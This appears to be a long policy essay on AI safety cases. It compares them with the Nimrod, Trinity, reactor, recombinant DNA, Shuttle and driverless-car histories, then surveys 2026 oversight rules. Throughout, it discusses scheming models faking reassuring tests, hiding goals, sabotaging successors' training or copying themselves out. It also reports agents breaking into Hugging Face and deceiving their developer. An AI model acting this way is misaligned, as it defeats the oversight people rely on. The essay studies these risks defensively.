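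The author who collected these replies would ideally like governments to require strong safety cases, but doubts that the AI safety field should put more effort into them now. On this view, technical researchers should choose work that would be useful even if no one requires a safety case. A better method for detecting scheming would qualify, but a better safety case template might not.

### The Nimrod safety case

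A weak safety case can do harm if people rely on it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft about a year and a half earlier.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, reports that fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The design had carried this danger for decades, and the safety case missed it. The Ministry of Defence had left the safety case entirely to the manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped, and few even knew it existed. Officials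 signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been dealt with properly.

The Nimrod Review, published in 2009, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

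Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents about it, partly to justify their fees. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked that the right process had been followed rather than whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash several years earlier.

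Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Nimrod would have been safer without one. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with help from those who operate the equipment, and to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the equipment was safe.

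AI developers already write their own safety cases, so they avoid one of these faults. They may be more prone to assuming that a system is safe because nothing terrible has happened yet. Each new model resembles earlier ones that caused no catastrophe, just as each Nimrod flight resembled thousands before it.

### Arguing for safety and arguing for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes or wants to show. It could affect both the company and the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her concern that regulators who read a safety case adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging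 it. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, if the problem is so serious, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation.

Bias can turn a useful safety case into a harmful one. In the example at the start of this section, 20% of dangerous models pass. If wishful thinking raised that to 60%, the result of releasing only after a pass would average −1.95, which is worse than never releasing anything. A developer that did not know about the bias would still expect to gain 2.05. The policy stops being worthwhile once about 40% of dangerous models pass.

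One possible remedy is for reviewers to read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case, as Clymer and his co-authors proposed. Suppose that a second team writing risk cases caught half of the dangerous models that would otherwise pass, but also reduced the share of safe models that pass from 90% to 85%. The policy would then be worth about 2.8 instead of 2.05.

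Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The ministry rejected them even though the government accepted almost all of the Nimrod Review's 84 recommendations, according to *Piper 25*, Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry. But the review's risk case was a single document about how to manage a system's risks, so its rejection is little evidence of whether a second team of critics would help.

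Feakins and colleagues prefer to reduce bias by starting the safety case early in development, which leaves a team less freedom to choose convenient evidence at the end. They also warn that AI researchers cannot justify safety cases by pointing to other industries unless they also use those industries' methods.

Their own example shows how easily the problem can return. The top-level goal in their diagram is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophe, with supporting arguments and evidence below. Haddon-Cave warns that people can start from a goal like this and work backwards until the diagram supports it. He agrees with two York safety experts, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that people writing a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where more work is needed, instead of claiming that the system is safe.

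Shlegeris doubts that other industries are a good guide for AI. Their engineers mostly manage very complicated machines, whereas the main danger from advanced AI is that the AI, or a person using it, will try to defeat the safeguards. A scheming model might deliberately produce reassuring test results for its developer to cite. A second team arguing that the model is dangerous would then help less, because it would be working from the same misleading results.

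### Whether safety cases improve outcomes

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) describes the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. All three authors work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they have no obvious motive to understate its value. The main review of the subject relied on earlier publications and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare.

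Better studies would be difficult to do because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share the data behind them, nobody runs otherwise identical projects with and without one, and little funding is available. Most safety work is hard to study for the same reasons, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to think that safety cases fail. Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives, such as detailed technical standards for each industry. Writing a safety case always costs money that engineers could have spent on something else, so even one that does no harm itself can make a system less safe if it replaces better work.

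Methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves have a similar weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of the proposed methods gives trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of these methods usually show that a method gives a plausible answer in one example, without checking it against experiments or past accidents.

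AI developers could run an experiment that aircraft engineers could not, in which they train a set of models, secretly give some of them dangerous flaws, and ask several teams to decide which to release. Some teams would write safety cases and others plain risk analyses, and some of each would have a second team arguing against them. The results would replace the invented 90% and 20% with real figures and show whether arguing for safety makes people miss more flaws. They would be less informative about scheming, because a flaw that researchers know how to plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

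## Hazardous technologies used before their safety could be shown

People have often used dangerous technologies before they could show that they were safe, relying on something other than proof. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the Space Shuttle and driverless cars all started this way. These cases may make going ahead look safer than it is, because no one could have survived to record a case in which a technology destroyed humanity.

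### The first atomic bomb

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. For this to happen, the heat would have to make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to go to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

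Emil Konopinski then studied the problem more closely at Los Alamos. The report he wrote with Cloyd Marvin and Teller compares how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the fire goes out. Where the physicists did not know a value, they assumed a dangerous one, for example that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough. The losses were still larger at every temperature, with the narrowest margin, about 1.6 to 1, near 100 billion degrees. To start a fire at that temperature, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across, far beyond the capability of any bomb then planned.

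In the terms used for AI safety cases, this was a good inability argument because it explained why the catastrophe could not happen. A second argument, in an article by Bethe republished in 2020, compared the bomb with the stars. Nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than in a star, and even in the sun, protons would take several million years to use up the carbon. Later calculations confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway nuclear reaction.

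The physicists' report ends less confidently than it begins, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that further research was needed. He argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without knowing whether it was safe.

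The comparison is flawed because the physicists' report is dated August 1946, 13 months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is hard to tell what doubts they recorded before the test. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain.

There is also a dispute about how much risk was thought acceptable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He had supposedly approved the test because the odds of disaster were slightly below his limit. Later accounts disagree about the figure:

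| Account | Odds of igniting the atmosphere |
|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) | 3 in 100,000 |
| Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* | 3 in a million |
| Horgan | 1 in 3 million |
| Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* | 3 in 10 million |

Bethe thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton. He told Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The calculation shows that the necessary conditions can't arise, and doesn't give a probability. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did consider a risk of about three in a million borderline acceptable in wartime. With 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. As a limit, it is more than 800 times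 stricter than Greenblatt's bar of 0.25%. Kent thinks even this limit is far too lax, since consistency with the rules on radiation hazards would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Very few people took part in these decisions. When Enrico Fermi built the first reactor in the middle of Chicago in 1942, Compton approved it without telling the university's president, later explaining that the president could only have said no (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016)). The 1945 bomb test also had a deadline. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked, so General Leslie Groves ordered the test for 16 July and would not postpone it (*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021)). Kent recommends that society agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment join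 the debate.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, and argues that better estimates of it would matter for policy as Compton's estimate did for the first atomic test. But the physicists knew which reaction they feared and understood the forces involved, whereas nobody can do a similar calculation for whether training will produce a scheming model.

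Trinity was also a single test of one question, whereas AI developers keep building more capable models. If each new generation carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Häggström makes the same point about people who would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI. If they accepted that risk for each release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

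### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, first relied on distance to protect the public. A 1950 rule set the radius in miles of the empty zone around a reactor at one hundredth of the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, typical of large plants today, would have needed a radius of more than 17 miles. That would have kept reactors far from the cities that needed their electricity. Companies instead enclosed reactors in strong, airtight buildings, and the commission let them build closer.

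In March 1957 the commission published WASH-740, a study of how bad an accident could be. In its worst case, a large release of radioactive material from a reactor 30 miles from a city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. WASH-740 gave no firm probability for such an accident. Some experts refused to estimate one, and the others' guesses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

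Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies did not want to build plants that could bankrupt them. Six months after WASH-740, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act required operators to buy the private insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the worst-case damage. This guaranteed some money for victims, but it also weakened the financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Congress meant the Act to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024. Reactor owners now share the cost of a large accident through a common pool of around $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

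The first full estimate of the risk of reactor accidents, WASH-1400, came out in 1975, when more than 50 American power reactors were already running. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team listed the ways an accident could begin and estimated the chance that each safety system would then fail. They concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Their summary suggested that 100 reactors posed about the same risk to the public as meteorites.

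In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its estimates. The panel could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate the chance of a meltdown by then was less than 5%.

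Worldwide, five large power reactors have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is five times the rate Rasmussen estimated, although he studied only American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. Three of the five meltdowns were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled all three reactors' backup power. Containment worked better than estimated, with the building at Three Mile Island keeping in nearly all of the dangerous material. Chernobyl had no comparable building.

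OpenAI also relies on containment during training, but its agents, unlike radioactive material, can search for a way out. The risk is also harder to estimate for AI because, as Karnofsky notes, the dangers are vaguer. Even nuclear engineers took 18 years after WASH-740 to produce a full estimate, and they understated its uncertainty.

Liability is a weaker comparison. It could make developers more careful about accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where a victim can sue and a company can pay. It can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a developer that expected to be destroyed along with everyone else.

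### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody knew how likely this was, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

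The meeting replaced the pause with containment matched to each experiment's risk. Experiments that seemed safe needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms with filtered air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would probably do no harm. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned these ideas into rules for the research it paid for. The scientists who wanted to do the work had therefore largely set its conditions. One exception was Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council temporarily banned the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

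The containment also let researchers safely test whether their worries were justified. In one set of experiments, they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. No known epidemic has come from the work that Berg's letter asked scientists to postpone. Nobody had quantified the danger, so there is no estimate to compare with this record.

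AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, but did not agree to pause anything. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s had several advantages over AI developers. Most of them worked at universities, with little money at stake, and a few public funders could enforce the rules that followed. The pause delayed their work by only months, and everyone stopped together. They could also test the danger directly because bacteria, unlike a scheming model, don't behave differently when tested.

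### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, described the disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

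The available evidence supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and argued that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Estimates for the main engines varied almost as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

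NASA relied on its record of successful flights instead. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case it had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Similarly, a new bridge's design has failed if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, even if the bridge doesn't collapse.

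NASA also loosened its rules for the engines. At first, it would approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. It later applied the rule to individual parts, and then limited some turbine blades to 1,375 seconds, even though it had already found cracks at that running time. Finally, some argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

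NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA used what it learned from 30 years of flying to estimate in hindsight the risk at each stage. A press report on an internal NASA study, reposted on the space history site collectSPACE, gives a risk of disaster of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. If those figures are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident without a disaster.

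Those 24 successes could not have settled the argument between managers and engineers, because 24 safe flights in a row are almost certain if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000 and still 79% likely if it is 1 in 100. Like the Nimrod's 30 safe years, a run of AI models released without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, and weaker still if the next one is more capable.

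AI developers can also loosen their rules as their models approach a limit. Anthropic published its reasons when it changed its threshold for automated AI research, so outsiders can at least dispute them. The break-ins of 2026 resemble the space shuttle's eroded O-rings, because both were warnings that a system was not behaving as designed. By Feynman's reasoning, if an escaping agent did little damage, its developer should not count that as a margin of safety. The analogy is weaker for scheming, because NASA could inspect the O-rings after each flight, while a model hiding its goals might leave no comparable damage to find.

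### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do this. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers would take billions of miles. The paper concluded that the fleets of the time might need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so companies could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

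States such as Arizona and California let companies go ahead anyway, usually in stages. The cars first drove with a human ready to take over, then without one in a few districts, and then across whole cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. That was less than half of the 275 million, but injuries are much more common than deaths. At the 2016 human rate of about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet with no injuries would need only about 4 million miles to pass the same test. Waymo's cars did injure people, but the company reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is the company's own comparison, though it uses crash reports that American regulators require.

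Other companies did worse, and their failures quickly became public. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its tests. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, giving as one reason that the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service.

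AI developers follow a similar approach when they release a model to a few organisations, watch how people use it and then expand access. This suits common problems such as mistakes in code or harmful answers, because a widely used model produces enough of them to measure. It is less suited to the danger Greenblatt has in mind, that a model will try to seize power. Injuries are useful evidence about deaths because similar crashes cause both, but a model that never deletes a file without permission might still be waiting for a chance to seize power. Häggström adds that no amount of testing covers every situation in which a model will be used. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly before release that the risk is small.

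A single car crash also harms only a few people, so a regulator can accept some crashes as part of learning, provided that self-driving cars crash less often than the drivers they replace. A regulator cannot make the same allowance for an AI failure that ends in permanent loss of control.

### What could stand in for proof

The table shows what each substitute needs in order to protect people when nobody can show that a technology is safe.

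| Substitute | Where people used it | Must failures be survivable? | Must failures be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument from known science | Trinity | No, if it is right | No |
| Containment | Reactors, recombinant DNA | No, if it holds | Only to find and repair leaks |
| Small scale | Driverless cars in a few districts | Yes | Yes, before expansion |
| Reversibility | Cruise's permits | Yes | Yes, in time to act |
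| Liability | Reactors | Yes, since someone must sue and someone must pay | Yes, and traceable to a company |
| A pause by practitioners | Recombinant DNA | No | No |

NASA's successful flights are not in the table because they offered no protection if the Shuttle turned out to be dangerous.

Small scale, reversibility and liability can help with today's models. OpenAI's agents did limited damage at Hugging Face, the victim noticed, and OpenAI could stop them. Detection is already less reliable, since Anthropic was slow to notice that its models had hacked real websites. Reversibility is also limited, because a company can withdraw a model from its customers but can't recall weights that it has published or that somebody has stolen.

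Limiting a release may also fail to keep the risk small. A driverless car restricted to one district can hurt people only there, but an AI model used by a few hundred researchers inside one company could sabotage the training of its successor or copy itself to outside computers.

Containment and a pause are the most relevant to TEDAI because neither depends on surviving a failure. Containment has to work the first time, against a system that may be better at finding flaws in the containment than the people who designed it. A pause avoids that problem while it lasts, but developers need some way to end it. The biologists ended theirs after seven months because weakened bacteria and sealed rooms gave them a safer way to continue. The nearest equivalent for AI is control, which by Greenblatt's estimates would not reduce the risk from TEDAI enough by itself.

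## Rules that let deployment proceed on weaker evidence

If developers cannot make high-assurance safety cases and a government does not want to stop them, it can still set conditions on how they continue. The table compares the main options as they stood in late 2026. None of them requires developers to show, before a release, that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated number.

| Option | What must the developer show? | Who judges? | What happens if it can't? |
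|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | That it published its safety rules, followed them and reported serious incidents | State officials | A fine |
| EU Code of Practice | That the risk is acceptable by criteria the developer chose | The developer, then the European Commission | The developer adds safeguards or holds the model back; the Commission can also impose fines or restrictions |
| Embedded evaluators | That its claims hold up when outsiders examine them | Evaluators the developer picked | A critical report |
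| White House accord | That its internal controls work | An outside auditor and a board committee | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Liability | Nothing in advance | A court, usually after the harm | Damages or a court order |
| Restricted release | That its limits on users and uses will hold | Usually the developer | It narrows access |

### Publishing the rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A company that trains very large models and earns more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

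Neither law sets a limit on risk. A company whose framework accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe could comply by publishing the framework and keeping to it. Unlike earlier voluntary policies, though, the laws make a company answerable for breaking its own published rules.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it may not have qualified, unless the agents' deception of OpenAI brought it under another part of the definition. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposes closing part of this gap by requiring a developer to promptly warn any organisation whose protected systems its model breaks into during development or testing.

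California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had trouble getting information from OpenAI even with a subpoena. His complaint against the company, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), alleges that OpenAI sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

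### When the developer sets the bar

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer defines its own risk tiers, decides which tiers it will accept, and allows a margin for error. It may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then reassess the risk.

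The developer has to defend a conclusion, as in a safety case, but it also chooses the standard. In the framework it wrote partly to comply with the Code, OpenAI says it has placed models in a higher tier when it could not rule out that they belonged there. This is a cautious way to classify a model's abilities, but OpenAI gives no similar rule for the harder question of whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable.

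Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to challenge a developer's judgment. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and require changes. It can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American state law described here gives officials comparable power over a model.

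The Commission may find the power hard to use in Karnofsky's grey zone. It can demand extra safeguards once its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, but substantiating a concern could be as hard for the Commission as showing safety is for the developer. Arguing that the developer had not assessed the risk properly would probably be easier.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

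Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI supports, adds independent audits to the disclosure approach. California's legislature has passed two bills on AI auditors. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence rules. Both bills were headed to the governor on 9 September. As Lehane describes them, neither would specify how much risk an auditor should accept.

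Some companies have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

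Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's four assessors started in November on narrower terms. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project lasting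 only six weeks.

These limits matter because a small team can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Suppose three of a company's records reveal a serious problem. Evaluators who read a random 5% of the records have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of those three. They can do much better if employees tell them where to look, so restricting those conversations removes one of the best ways for a small team to find problems.

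Evaluators can cover more material by using AI, but then they have to trust the AI. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The problem could get worse with more capable models. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, developers carefully consider whether it has manipulated the evidence. An auditor who uses a developer's own model to audit that developer would have to consider this too.

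Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its evaluators can stop a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic might also test each other's models. In September they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so but had not completed it (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Each would get API access to the models the other already sells. A competitor has the skill to find serious flaws and a motive to look for them. But it would find them after release, and the agreement would not cover unreleased models that a company uses for its own research.

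### The standards body and the accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, that the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Their list of possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, one of the experts whose risk estimates Greenblatt would use to judge a safety case, but they had not yet approached everyone on it.

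The model for the authority is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, a federal agency supervises it, and it can bar people from the industry. The AI companies are planning their body without government oversight and do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Unless a law backed the authority, a developer that failed its tests could presumably leave.

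The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document contains no penalties, names no auditors and puts no agency in charge. The accord also does not specify what an auditor has to test.

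The accord may still have some force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke them. AI Central's newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the companies promised only what they were already doing and set no deadlines. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the accord could have bound him, so it probably explains little of that decision.

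In November OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies joined six governments in a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration.

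### Who should decide that an argument is good enough

Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. National regulators could do this, using similar standards of evidence across countries to avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, independent bodies could review the arguments under voluntary agreements.

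Under such a system, a company could fail the outside body's review. If a release depended on that body's decision, the system would resemble a safety case regime, though how strong a case had to be would depend on the body's standard.

Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI, unlike aviation or restaurants, has no universal standards for safety testing (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). In the same article, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, says the companies want to set the terms of their audits and choose the auditors, and are not asking for more oversight from that centre.

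Cato counts this freedom as an advantage, since it avoids the problems of government licensing, but it also lets a company shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a dangerous model. A company that consulted all five and published only the most favourable report would have an 83% chance of getting an approval. Certifying the auditors would raise the general standard, but to stop companies from choosing the verdict, a public body would also have to assign the auditors or make companies publish every report.

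### Making the company pay

Liability rules don't depend on a regulator being able to estimate how safe a model is. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Insurance can put a price on that risk in advance. An insurer risks its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. It can work from a rough estimate of the risk, without proof that a model is safe, as long as the premium is high enough to cover errors in that estimate. This could work for break-ins and data leaks, which may happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Insurers would have no such record for catastrophes, and one claim could bankrupt them. They therefore limit what they will pay, as they did for nuclear reactors before the Price-Anderson Act.

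The incentive also weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause $50 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would save society $50 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard would save it only $500 million. That is less than the safeguard's price, so the company would do better not to buy it. A court could partly correct this by awarding extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. Mowshowitz similarly says that some expected damage from OpenAI's training accidents might be acceptable if the company could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

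Lawsuits can also change what a company does. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cites at least 80 incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

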